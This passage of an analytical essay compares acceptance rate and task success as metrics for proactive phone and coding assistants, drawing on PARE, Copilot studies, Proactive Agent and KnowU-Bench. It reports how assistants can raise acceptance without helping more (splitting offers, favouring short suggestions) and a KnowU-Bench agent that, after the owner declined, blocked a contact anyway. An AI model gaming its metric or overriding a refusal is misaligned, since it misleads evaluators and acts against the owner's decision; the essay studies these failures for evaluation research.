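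A second control run with a higher limit, such as thirty turns, would also be useful, since real phone owners do not stop after ten actions. If the user alone then reached most of the goals, the assistant's main benefit would be the effort it saves. The number of actions the user still has to take would measure that saving better than the success rate.

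## The case for judging by accepted proposals

A program that finds soap on the shopping list can't tell whether the owner wanted an assistant to add it. The owner's decision to accept or reject the proposal is better evidence, because only the owner knows whether there is already soap in the cupboard, whether they were about to add it themselves, and whether this is a bad time to be asked.

Users who accept a proposal also consent to the action. Nathani and colleagues worry that people will lose autonomy to proactive assistants and want a human to remain the only point of control, so PARE requires the assistant to ask first. An assistant with a high acceptance rate mostly offers to do things that people are willing to authorize. Still, consent is a better reason to require acceptance than to score assistants by it, just as surgeons need a patient's consent to operate but are not ranked by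 the share of patients who agree.

Acceptance is also easier to measure on real phones. A program can rarely check whether a goal was completed, but it can log whether the user accepted each proposal, so a developer can keep measuring acceptance after releasing the assistant.

### What a refused offer costs

Useless offers do not lower an assistant's success score, but they do interrupt its owner. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out the price of such interruptions for GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code in grey text when a programmer pauses. Reading a suggestion takes time. A programmer who accepts it may have to correct it, and one who rejects it has to write the code by hand. If *p* is the probability of acceptance, and the suggestion appears without delay, the expected time is:

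*Time with the suggestion = reading + p × correcting + (1 − p) × writing by hand*

Without a suggestion, the programmer spends only the time it takes to write the code by hand. The suggestion therefore saves time only if:

*p > reading / (writing by hand − correcting)*

Suppose the phone's owner needs 5 seconds to read and answer the soap offer, 30 seconds to add soap by hand, and 5 seconds to check the assistant's work. Accepting the offer then saves 25 seconds of work, so the offer is worth making if the chance of acceptance is above 5/25, or 20%. If the owner has to open the roommate's message to understand the offer, and reading and answering take 15 seconds in all, the chance has to be above 60%.

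Reading an offer takes the user the same time whether they accept or refuse it, so in this model a refused offer is a pure loss, however good it was. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out any benefit a rejected suggestion may still have, such as teaching the user something.

### Training a model to say yes and no

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) aimed to maximize the expected acceptance rate of their agent's proposals. At each moment, the agent received a record of what a computer user had been doing and either predicted a task the user might want done or stayed silent.

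The researchers needed examples of good and bad proposals. They recorded real computer use, including keystrokes, mouse clicks and browsing, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate more activity in the same style. Nine language models then proposed tasks for each moment, and the researchers kept the five proposals that were most alike. Three annotators labelled each proposal "accept", "reject" or "reject all", where "reject all" meant that nothing in the record showed a need for help. The majority label was used. This produced 1,760 labelled entries.

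The third label allowed Lu and colleagues to count an agent's silence as accepted when the user needs nothing, which makes their definition of acceptance broader than PARE's. One weakness of the labels is that the annotators judged somebody else's activity from a written record, without the private knowledge that makes a user's own answer valuable.

The researchers used 1,640 of the entries to train a reward model, a language model that predicts how people would judge a proposal. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The trained version writes a short thought in the user's voice and then accepts or rejects. On the other 120 entries it agreed with the annotators' majority 110 times, and its F1 score was 91.80%. F1 combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's yeses that were right, and recall is the share of the cases deserving a yes that it found:

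*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The published figures imply that all ten of the reward model's errors were on entries where the assistant proposed nothing. It agreed with people on all 60 entries that had a proposal. GPT-4o without special training agreed on only 61 of the 120 entries, because it accepted every unwanted proposal. This is a good reason to train a judge on human answers instead of asking a language model to play the user. But 60 proposals is a small test, and the random split may have put proposals about the same moment into both the training and test sets.

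Lu and colleagues then trained agents on 6,790 generated events and tested them on 233 events from real computer use, with the reward model as judge. The best agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-7B, had an F1 score of 66.47%, compared with 64.60% for GPT-4o and 60.74% for Qwen2-7B before training. In this test, precision is the share of proposals the judge accepted, and recall falls whenever the agent stays silent when the user needs help.

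The best agent had a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.78%, so the judge refused about half of its proposals. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that the agent stayed silent at only about 2% of the events. An agent that makes a proposal at every event and has half of them accepted would get an F1 score of 67%. Training had raised the acceptance rate by about six points, from 44.00%, but the agent had hardly learned when to stay silent. The paper notes that the models still tended to offer as much help as possible.

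### Raising the rate without helping more

An acceptance rate ignores every need the assistant fails to notice. Lu and colleagues produced a clear case of this when they let GPT-4o-mini see the reward model's opinion of a draft proposal before deciding what to do. The share of its proposals that the judge accepted rose from 35.28% to 63.54%. Its recall fell from 100% to 55.45%, which means that for every 55 accepted proposals there were 45 moments when the agent said nothing to a user who needed help. Somebody who looked only at the acceptance rate would have seen a big improvement. (The same reward model gave the advice and the marks, so even that improvement is somewhat flattering.)

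Records from real Copilot users show the same tradeoff. Mozannar and colleagues trained a program on the responses of 535 programmers at Microsoft to predict which suggestions people would reject. In past data, the program could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. They estimate that acceptance would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, but call this a probable overestimate. Excluding the accepted suggestions that would have been hidden gives about 38%. Either way, the rate would rise steeply without any suggestion improving, and programmers would lose about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. This may well be worthwhile, since they would also avoid reading more than ten unwanted suggestions for each one they lost. The acceptance rate can't show whether it is, because it doesn't count the lost suggestions.

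An assistant that never makes a proposal has no acceptance rate, because the formula divides by the number of proposals. If an assistant makes one obvious proposal in 143 scenarios and the user accepts it, its acceptance rate is 100%. PARE reports the proposal rate, the share of turns with a proposal, which would show how rarely such an assistant makes proposals. But a low proposal rate can come from good judgement or from missing what the user needs.

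An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by splitting its help into smaller pieces. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, who worked on Copilot at GitHub, warn in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) that showing each suggestion in two halves would probably raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone. Suppose a phone assistant makes one useless offer and then a good one, to remove three expensive apartments from a saved list. If the owner accepts only the good offer, the acceptance rate is one out of two. If the assistant asks about each apartment separately, the rate rises to three out of four, but the owner has to answer two more questions for the same result.

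Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a system that picks suggestions by their predicted acceptance would favor short ones. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point, from the first word or symbol to the complete code. A model trained on the Copilot answers then picked the version it predicted programmers would be most likely to accept. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, its choice fell within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was just the first word or symbol. Every candidate was correct, so the longer ones would have saved more work. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short themselves, and this could explain part of the effect.

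GitHub's *The road to better completions* has since described a similar problem in Copilot. The original version aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but its developers realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They now also count how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. Problems with rewards continued, however, and an early version of the newer model favoured long suggestions too heavily and filled them with comments.

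### When the user says neither yes nor no

PARE's simulated user can defer a proposal as well as accept or reject it. An episode can also end before the user has dealt with a proposal, which Nathani and colleagues then call truncated. In the table below, the first four columns of figures are shares of all proposals, and the last three show what became of the deferred ones.

| Assistant | Accepted | Rejected | Deferred | Truncated | Deferred, then accepted | Deferred, then rejected | Deferred, then cut off |
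|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% | 2.3% | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.6% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 28.7% | 5.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.1% | 7.4% | 23.4% | 5.1% | 25.2% | 3.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 14.7% | 18.3% | 5.5% | 25.5% | 9.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56.3% | 14.1% | 26.5% | 3.2% | 25.5% | 9.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9% | 15.3% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 27.4% | 10.2% | 62.4% |
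| Gemma 3 4B | 16.0% | 6.4% | 74.7% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 79.5% |

Gemma has the lowest acceptance rate and also the lowest rejection rate, slightly below Claude's. Its simulated user deferred three quarters of the proposals, and in four out of five of those cases the ten turns ran out before the user gave an answer. Counting only the proposals that the user eventually accepted or rejected, Gemma's acceptance rate would be between 55% and 62%, depending on which published figures are used.

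For all seven assistants, more proposals ended without an answer than with a refusal, though the pattern was milder for the better ones. For Claude, about 14% went unanswered and 9% were refused. A developer who assumes that users didn't want the proposals they didn't accept would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

Nathani and colleagues interpret a deferral as a sign that the assistant made its proposal too early. The deferrals that the user resolved support this for six of the seven assistants, since the user accepted 72% to 87% of them after reading the email. The user accepted only about half of Gemma's, so many of its proposals were probably bad as well as early, and waiting would not have helped.

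The ten-turn limit strongly affects the acceptance rate. If GPT-5's user had accepted the cut-off proposals as often as the deferred ones it did settle, GPT-5's acceptance rate would have been about 85% instead of 70%. That estimate is probably too high, because the user may have taken longest over the proposals it found least convincing. Running the same scenarios with twenty or thirty turns would show how much of the gap comes from the limit, and the paper suggests studying larger turn limits.

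Human judges also often find that assistants respond at the wrong time. In the study by Pei and colleagues, annotators marked a response as premature if it came before it would have been useful. They marked about half of the responses they rejected as premature, almost three times as many as they marked as too late. A developer can fix a premature offer by making the assistant wait a turn, but fixing an offer based on a wrong guess requires making the assistant guess more accurately.

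### Acceptance in tools that people use

The link between acceptance and usefulness is best documented in code completion, because millions of programmers accept or reject suggestions every day. In early 2022, Ziegler and colleagues matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with records of how they had used the tool. The survey asked whether Copilot made them more productive, less frustrated, faster and so on. Of the usage measures, acceptance rate was the best single predictor of the combined answers.

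Measures of what happened to the code afterwards correlated less well with the survey answers. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with them. The authors had expected the opposite, but concluded that a rough suggestion which gives the programmer something to work with may be worth more than a perfect line that saves a few keystrokes. These results are the best field evidence for the acceptance view.

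This evidence is not very strong, though. The correlation was 0.24, so acceptance accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. People who like Copilot may both accept more and rate it higher, and people can feel productive without being productive. Programmers who mostly worked on weekdays also accepted less than others, and people accepted less when they worked outside their usual times.

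*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a controlled study, measured both how often programmers accepted suggestions and how quickly they finished tasks. Its 243 participants, mostly computer science students, solved programming tasks with one of several models or with none. They accepted 9% of the inline suggestions from CodeLlama-7b but only 5% of those from the larger CodeLlama-34b, which they also rated as less helpful. People using the larger model, either inline or through a chat window, finished tasks about 64 seconds faster than people without help, who took 400 seconds on average. People using the smaller model were 10 seconds slower than those without help. Neither the difference in acceptance nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant, so the results suggest, but do not prove, that a model whose suggestions are accepted less often can save more time.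 Among the inline models, GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate and also saved the most time.

Participants in that study were also three to ten times more likely to accept a suggestion when they had asked for it. A proactive assistant's low acceptance rate is therefore partly due to offering help that users didn't request.

The closest field parallel to a proactive phone assistant comes from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built into a working code editor, that offered to improve code quality. The researchers logged 229 offers to 15 professional developers over five days of normal work. Developers could engage with an offer, dismiss it or ignore it, which is close to PARE's yes, no and deferral.

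| When the offer came | Offers | Engaged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history | 155 | 52% | not stated |
| After the developer had submitted an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer had turned down an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Kuo and colleagues attribute the differences to timing, since people who have just finished something are ready to review it. That is plausible, but the offers also differed in content. Someone who has just turned down an AI's edit may not want another AI suggestion at any time, and one participant compared those offers to advertising. Interviews with seven JetBrains developers before the study provide better evidence on timing. The developers said they often dismissed a suggestion because they were moving on to another task, not because they disapproved of it.

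The Copilot research supports the same conclusion. 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or looking something up. *When to Show a Suggestion?* could predict whether they accepted a suggestion with 83.6% accuracy using these labels, compared with 61.9% without them. So a person can accept or reject the same suggestion depending on what they are doing. The same is probably true on phones, where people also switch between tasks all the time. PARE's simulated user pursues one goal per episode and has nothing away from the phone to attend to, so it captures only part of this effect.

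The link between acceptance and usefulness carries over less well to phones. A programmer sees the whole suggestion before accepting it, so acceptance partly reflects the quality of the finished work, whereas a phone's owner has seen only a description. The offers in the JetBrains study were closer to the phone case, because developers had to engage before they could see the suggestions. They engaged with about half of the offers made after they finished a piece of work, but only four of the 15 developers rated the suggestions as reliable. Mistakes on a phone can also be harder to undo. A programmer can quickly delete a bad line of code, but a phone's owner may be unable to take back a message the assistant sent to the wrong person.

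## The case for reporting both: where the two measures disagree

The two measures describe different parts of the job, which is the argument for reporting both. An accepted proposal is evidence that the assistant noticed a real need and explained its offer well enough for the user to agree, while a fulfilled goal shows that somebody probably then met the need.

Neither the acceptance rate nor the success rate determines the other. An assistant that made only welcome offers but failed every task could have an acceptance rate of 100% and a success rate of 0%. Real assistants might never come close to that. If stronger models were always better on both measures, reporting one would be enough, so the case for reporting both depends on how real assistants behave.

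### Results for seven assistants

In PARE's main results, success@4 is the share of scenarios that succeeded in at least one of the four runs, and success^4 is the share that succeeded in all four. The figure for read actions is the average number of times per episode the assistant looked something up without changing anything.

| Assistant | Success rate | Success@4 | Success^4 | Proposal rate | Acceptance rate | Read actions |
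|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 64.3% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% | 21.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 60.8% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 57.3% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% | 19.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 35.0% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
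| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 8.8 |

Across the seven assistants, acceptance and success have a correlation of about 0.8, so either measure is enough to tell strong assistants from weak ones. But some assistants that score similarly on one measure differ on the other.

The better assistants also looked more things up, and Nathani and colleagues conclude that an assistant has to observe enough before it can guess a goal correctly. This is plausible, but Qwen succeeded almost twice as often as Llama while looking things up at the same rate. Stronger models may also read more because they are better at choosing what to look for.

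Newer models have since replaced all the large ones in the table. By October 2026, Pei and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, but their study had people judge single responses, so it has no comparable success rate. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on PARE's 143 scenarios. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses PARE's phone with GPT-5 as the assistant, but it uses its own tasks to study manipulation by outsiders. The best success rate, 42%, is therefore out of date as a measure of what assistants can do, and the comparisons between columns are more useful than the individual figures.

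### Equal success, different acceptance

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash reached practically the same share of goals, but the user accepted 78.2% of Claude's proposals and only 67.1% of Gemini's. Based on the proposal rates, if every episode ran for its full ten turns, Claude made about 128 proposals per 100 episodes, of which the user did not accept 28, and Gemini made about 191, of which the user did not accept 63. Gemini's user therefore had to deal with more than twice as many unaccepted proposals for the same 42 goals. Most phone owners would surely prefer Claude, but the success rates alone do not show this difference.

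The difference in acceptance is far larger than the variation between runs. The tie in success is less certain, because the published margin of one percentage point accounts only for repeated runs of the same scenarios, not for the choice of scenarios. On a subset of 50 scenarios, with the same simulated user, Claude succeeded in 45.5% of runs and Gemini in 35.0%. A different set of 143 scenarios might have shown a difference in success too.

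Models with similar acceptance rates can still differ in how many of their proposals go unaccepted. The user accepted about 70% of GPT-5's proposals and 71% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but GPT-5 made far more of them, so about 84 per 100 episodes went unaccepted, compared with 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. Nathani and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence about what the user wants. Impatience may be a better word, since the user rejected few of GPT-5's proposals outright and left many unanswered.

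### Similar acceptance, different success

Qwen 3 4B and Gemini 3 Flash have similar acceptance rates but differ in task success. Qwen's acceptance rate is 63.7% and Gemini's is 67.1%. Their proposal rates are also close, so each received about 130 acceptances per 100 episodes. With those acceptances, Gemini reached 42 goals and Qwen reached 18 or 19.

Both assistants received permission to act about equally often, so this comparison is better evidence than Qwen's two rates alone that Qwen's main weakness is execution. But Qwen may also have offered to do smaller parts of the task, such as finding Alice's email instead of scheduling the meeting.

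Researchers could settle this by having Claude carry out Qwen's proposals. If success rose to around 40%, Qwen's proposals were good and its execution was the problem. If success stayed near 20%, the proposals were at fault.

Dividing accepted proposals by goals reached shows roughly how many acceptances each assistant needed per goal. The ratio was about 2.4 for Claude, 3.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.3 for GPT-5, 7.1 for Qwen and 13.4 for Llama. It shows a much larger difference in usefulness between Claude and GPT-5 than either published rate does, though it is not a failure rate. Calculating it requires both published rates and the proposal rate.

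### What four runs of the same scenario show

Claude succeeded at least once in 60.8% of scenarios but all four times in only 18.2%. According to *Claw-Eval* (2026), a large gap like this means that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates tasks that an agent solves always, sometimes and never. In these categories, Claude always succeeded in 26 scenarios, sometimes in 61 and never in 56.

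The average success rate does not show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance of solving any task. The first agent is much easier to use because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

Some simple arithmetic shows where Claude falls between these extremes. If an assistant has the same chance *p* of success in every scenario and the runs are independent, then:

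*success@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

*success^k = p^k*

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the formula for success@k with a separate *p* for each task. If *p* were 42% in every scenario, an assistant would succeed at least once in 89% of scenarios and all four times in 3%. An assistant that always succeeded in 42% of scenarios and always failed in the rest would score 42% on both measures. Claude's scores of 61% and 18% are about halfway between these two cases, so its result depends partly on the scenario and partly on luck.

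Nathani and colleagues compare assistants by dividing success@4 by success^4. The ratio is 3.3 for Claude and 17 for Llama, and they conclude that smaller models are "far less consistent". This ratio exaggerates the difference because it grows as the success rate falls. An assistant with a 42% chance of success in every scenario would have a ratio of about 29, and one with a 10% chance would have a ratio of more than 3,000, even though luck decides every run for both. Llama's ratio also depends on the only two scenarios, out of 143, in which it succeeded in all four runs. If it had done so in one more of the scenarios where it sometimes succeeded, the ratio would have dropped from 17 to about 11.

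Counting how often all runs agree, as *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) does for medical verdicts, has the opposite problem, because it treats consistent failure the same as consistent success. All four runs had the same result in 57% of scenarios for Claude and 93% for Gemma, but Gemma's rate was higher only because it almost always failed.

A fair comparison of consistency must account for the success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* does this by comparing the variation between runs with the greatest variation possible at that success rate. A similar score calculated from PARE's figures is 0 if every run's outcome is due to chance and 1 if each scenario always ends the same way. The scores below are ranges because the PARE paper does not state how many scenarios succeeded once, twice or three times. Claude scores between 0.45 and 0.56, and Llama between 0.27 and 0.37. Qwen, which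 like Llama is a small model, scores between 0.41 and 0.52, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash. Llama is therefore less consistent than Claude, but by much less than the ratios suggest, and its size alone does not explain the difference.

Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, which is also a language model and may open different apps or answer differently each time. The paper does not report acceptance across repeated runs, which would help show whether the assistant struggles to notice what the user needs or to carry out the task. For example, if the user accepted a proposal in all four runs of a scenario but only one run reached the goal, the problem would be in carrying out the task.

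### Failing tools and irrelevant notifications

When Nathani and colleagues made tool calls fail at random, proposal and acceptance rates stayed stable at every failure rate they tested. Claude's success rate remained between 40% and 45% even when four calls in ten failed, and Qwen's remained between 18% and 20%, but Llama's fell from 20% to 8%. (Llama's starting point is twice its success rate in the main results, so these tests may have used a different selection of scenarios.)

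An assistant can recover from many failures by trying again. Suppose a job takes three successful calls and each call has a 40% chance of failing, independently of earlier calls. An agent that stops at the first failure finishes the job 22% of the time. An agent that repeats failed calls finishes about 99% of the time within PARE's ten-step limit. The executing agent's prompt includes an instruction to try another approach after an error, so Llama probably often failed to follow it or picked an approach that did not work.

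Acceptance cannot reflect this weakness, because the user responds to the proposal before the executing agent makes its first call. Failed calls could still have disrupted the observing agent's research and led to worse proposals, but that agent can also try again. A developer who logged only acceptance would have missed that Llama's success rate fell by more than half.

Acceptance ranges from 17.6% to 78.2% across the seven assistants, so it does respond to differences between proposals, and its stability here doesn't by itself make it a poor measure. Acceptance would be expected to stay stable here if it measures the proposal and not how well the assistant carries it out.

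Proposal and acceptance rates also stayed stable for all assistants when the researchers added irrelevant notifications. Success rates held steady for Claude and Qwen, fell for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama, and stayed near zero for Gemma.

These results are harder to explain. Irrelevant notifications should make it harder for an assistant to tell what the user wants, leading to worse proposals and lower acceptance. Perhaps the simulated user accepted offers to deal with an advertising email, since its prompt allows proposals that respond to a notification. Or it may have used some of its ten actions to read advertisements. Either would lower success and could leave acceptance unchanged. The notification tests are therefore good evidence that one measure can change without the other, but weaker evidence about which ability is failing.

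### The same split in other tests

The tool failures reduced success without affecting acceptance. The argument for reporting both measures would be stronger if it also included the opposite case, where an assistant gets worse at noticing needs but not at doing the work.

*π-Bench* (2026) comes close to reporting both measures, with scores for proactivity and completeness. Its 100 tasks are for five simulated users, including a law trainee and a pharmacist, and each starts with a brief request or signal that leaves some requirements unstated. The proactivity score is the share of these hidden requirements that the agent meets without being told, or asks about before the user has to mention them. The completeness score is the share of checklist items that the agent's work satisfies.

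Some of the tasks build on earlier sessions with the same user. When the researchers removed those sessions, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by only 2.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell from 78.5% to 64.9%. Completeness fell less partly because the simulated user eventually supplies every requirement the agent misses. PARE's simulated user does not do this, so an assistant that misses a need in PARE is more likely to miss the goal too.

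*π-Bench* tests newer models than PARE, and they also rank differently on the two scores. Kimi K2.5 scored 43.1% for proactivity and 61.6% for completeness, while Seed2.0 Pro scored 58.4% and 52.1%. The largest gap between the two scores was in preparing legal cases for handover, where completeness averaged 84.1% and proactivity 38.1%. Agents could often draft the document but did not point out missing materials or necessary follow-up.

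People can also be more willing to accept flawed help than correct help. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues were willing to accept correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7% of cases, compared with 97.8% for help that was prepared during their time off but needed revision. Timing and quality both differed between these two options, so the figures do not show how much quality matters by itself.

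### The missing joint table

Averages do not show how often the user accepted a proposal but still missed the goal, or reached the goal without accepting anything.

A table could solve this by grouping all episodes according to whether the user accepted at least one proposal and whether the final state fulfilled the goal. The figures below are invented and describe two assistants that each make one proposal per episode, over 100 episodes.

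| Outcome (invented figures) | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal accepted, goal reached | 40 | 20 |
| Proposal accepted, goal missed | 30 | 50 |
| No proposal accepted, goal reached | 0 | 20 |
| No proposal accepted, goal missed | 30 | 10 |

Assistants A and B both have an acceptance rate of 70% and a success rate of 40%, so they would look identical in PARE's results. But 57% of A's episodes with an accepted proposal ended in success, compared with 29% of B's. Half of B's successes came in episodes where the user accepted nothing. B's developer should work on execution first. A's developer has a harder choice, because A's failures are evenly divided between episodes with an accepted proposal and episodes without one.

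The two rates only set limits on the table. In general, the number of episodes with both an accepted proposal and a reached goal is:

- at most the smaller of the two totals, which is 40 here
- at least the sum of the two totals minus the number of episodes, which is 70 + 40 − 100 = 10 here (or zero, if the sum comes out negative)

The PARE paper does not report one of these totals, the number of episodes in which an assistant had at least one proposal accepted. Claude received about 100 acceptances per 100 episodes, which could mean one in every episode, or two in half of them and none in the rest. Gemma received only about 25 per 100 episodes, so at least about 75 in 100 had no accepted proposal. Since only three in 100 succeeded, the executing agent never started work in most of Gemma's failures.

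The table would be much more useful with another column showing whether the assistant did what it had offered to do. Without it, an episode in which the assistant botched the job looks the same as one in which it did a small or irrelevant job well. These are the two explanations for Qwen's low success rate. Filling in the column would take some extra work, because a person or a language model would have to compare each accepted proposal with the changes the assistant then made.

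The basic table needs no new runs, because Nathani and colleagues already had the user's answers and the final result for all 4,004 episodes.

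## The case for also scoring silence, timing and trust

For most of the day, a phone's owner needs no help. An assistant that interrupts an evening of idle browsing with unwanted offers can still complete every useful task it takes on, and its acceptance rate will hardly fall if enough of its other offers are good. Help can also score full marks on task success and acceptance when the owner would have preferred it an hour later. Neither metric measures whether the owner trusts the assistant more or less at the end of the week.

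Some researchers want separate scores for staying silent, for timing and for how much an assistant does on its own. PARE's proposal rate measures how often an assistant makes a proposal, but not whether it should have made one.

### The probability at which acting beats waiting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out when an assistant should keep quiet. His test system, LookOut, was an add-on for the Outlook mail program. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

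The choice depends on four possible outcomes, because the user either has the need or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or waits. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Here are some invented utilities for the soap case:

| | Owner needs soap | Owner has soap already |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant adds soap | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Assistant waits | 0.4 | 1.0 |

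If *p* is the probability that the owner needs soap, the expected utilities are:

*Acting = p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.6*

*Waiting = p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1.0*

When the need is real, acting gains 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 over waiting. Call this the benefit. When there is no need, acting loses 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is the cost. Acting is better on average if *p* × benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × cost, and rearranging this gives the threshold:

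*p > cost / (cost + benefit)*

In the example, the threshold is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. An assistant that is 50% sure should add the soap, and one that is 30% sure should wait.

The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the owner is concentrating on something else, and lowering its utility from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the threshold to 60%. If the owner is in a hurry, a missed need does more harm, and lowering its utility from 0.4 to 0 instead reduces the threshold to 29%. The section on accepted proposals applies the same formula to Copilot suggestions, with seconds in place of utilities.

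The assistant can also ask first, which is usually a little worse than acting when the need is real and much better than acting when it isn't. If asking has a utility of 0.9 in both cases, the assistant should wait when the probability of a real need is below 17%, ask when it is between 17% and 75%, and act when it is above 75%. These two thresholds serve the same purpose as the "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds in Maes's agents, but here they are calculated from the utilities. Horvitz let users set either the utilities or the thresholds.

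LookOut's developers treated timing separately. They recorded how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar. People spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. Users would probably have turned down some of the offers they accepted if LookOut had made them a few seconds earlier.

An assistant whose threshold for acting is too low bothers people who need nothing, which lowers its acceptance rate. If the threshold is too high, the assistant leaves people without help, which lowers task success. But vague wording also lowers acceptance and botched work also lowers task success, so researchers can't tell from these scores alone whether the threshold is right. They also have to count how often the assistant acts when it should and how often it stays silent when it should, which requires test cases in which it should do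 nothing.

### Act, ask or stay silent

*KnowU-Bench* has 64 proactive tasks, which run on an emulated Android phone that belongs to one of four fictional people: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agent gets the time, the location, the current screen and a log of the owner's phone activity in recent weeks. It can act at once, ask for confirmation or stay silent. GPT-4o plays the owner and answers if the agent asks.

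Every situation occurs once for each of the four people, and the right response can differ from person to person. For example, when the owner arrives at the office in the morning, ordering coffee may suit one person and annoy another. The owner's habits are in a profile that the agent cannot see, so it has to infer them from the log. About a fifth of the entries in the standard version of the log are noise, such as advertisements and accidental taps.

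Three rates describe the agent's judgement:

- The Act rate covers tasks in which help is warranted, and measures how often the agent steps in.
- The Silent rate covers tasks in which help is unnecessary, and measures how often the agent leaves the phone alone.
- The Stop rate covers cases in which the owner has refused, and measures how often the agent then gives up.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best Act rate, 70.8%. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, had the best Silent rate, 73.7%, and a Stop rate of 75.0%. But its Act rate was only 31.8%, which means it missed about two thirds of the occasions when the user would have wanted help.

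Claude mostly made the opposite mistake. Unwarranted interventions made up 60% of its failures on proactive tasks. In another 20%, it didn't act when it should have. It got lost in an app in 15%, and carried on after a refusal in 5%. The paper gives an example of this last failure, without naming the model. The owner receives a text that reads "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The agent asks whether to act on it, and the owner says no. The agent then decides that the message is spam and blocks Bob.

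An obvious test of these scores is to compare them with those of an agent that never acts. The results cover eleven models and no such agent, but we can estimate its score from the published figures. Claude failed 20 of the 64 proactive tasks, so the percentages above correspond to 12 unwarranted interventions, 4 missed opportunities, 3 navigation failures and 1 case of ignoring a refusal. Its Act rate of 70.8% is 17 out of 24, and the 7 misses match the 4 missed opportunities plus the 3 navigation failures. Acting was therefore probably right in about 24 tasks and doing nothing in about 40.

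On that estimate, an agent that did nothing would succeed in roughly 63% of the proactive tasks. Claude succeeded in 69% of them. Seven of the eleven models scored below 50%, so they would have scored higher by doing nothing. Qwen3.5-9B came second with 66%, although it is a small model that solved fewer than one in ten of the tasks requiring knowledge of the owner's preferences. It may have reached that score largely by doing nothing.

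The success rate is therefore a poor measure of initiative in this benchmark, and the separate rates are much more informative. The silent agent would have an Act rate of 0% and a Silent rate of 100%. It would have no Stop rate, because no one would have to refuse it. The plain average of its Act and Silent rates would be 50%, and the same average for Qwen3.5-397B is only 53%.

Few tasks lead to a refusal, so the Stop rates probably depend on very small numbers. A rate of 75.0% could be three out of four, and the best rate, 83.3%, could be five out of six. The benchmark also defines "warranted" narrowly, mostly counting help as warranted only if the owner's profile contains a matching habit, such as turning off the alarm on Friday nights. An agent that pointed out an expiring passport would probably count as intruding, because renewing a passport isn't a habit.

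*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) closes the loophole for silent agents in a different way. It has 100 sequences of about 32 screenshots each, taken from real phones and computers, and the model has to suggest what the user will want done next. The researchers added irrelevant screens, such as aimless scrolling, to every sequence. Some sequences contain nothing else, and for those the right answer is to make no suggestion.

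The final score multiplies two numbers. One is the F1 score on sequences with a real need, and the other falls as the model makes more suggestions on the empty ones:

*Restraint score = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + false suggestions per empty sequence))*

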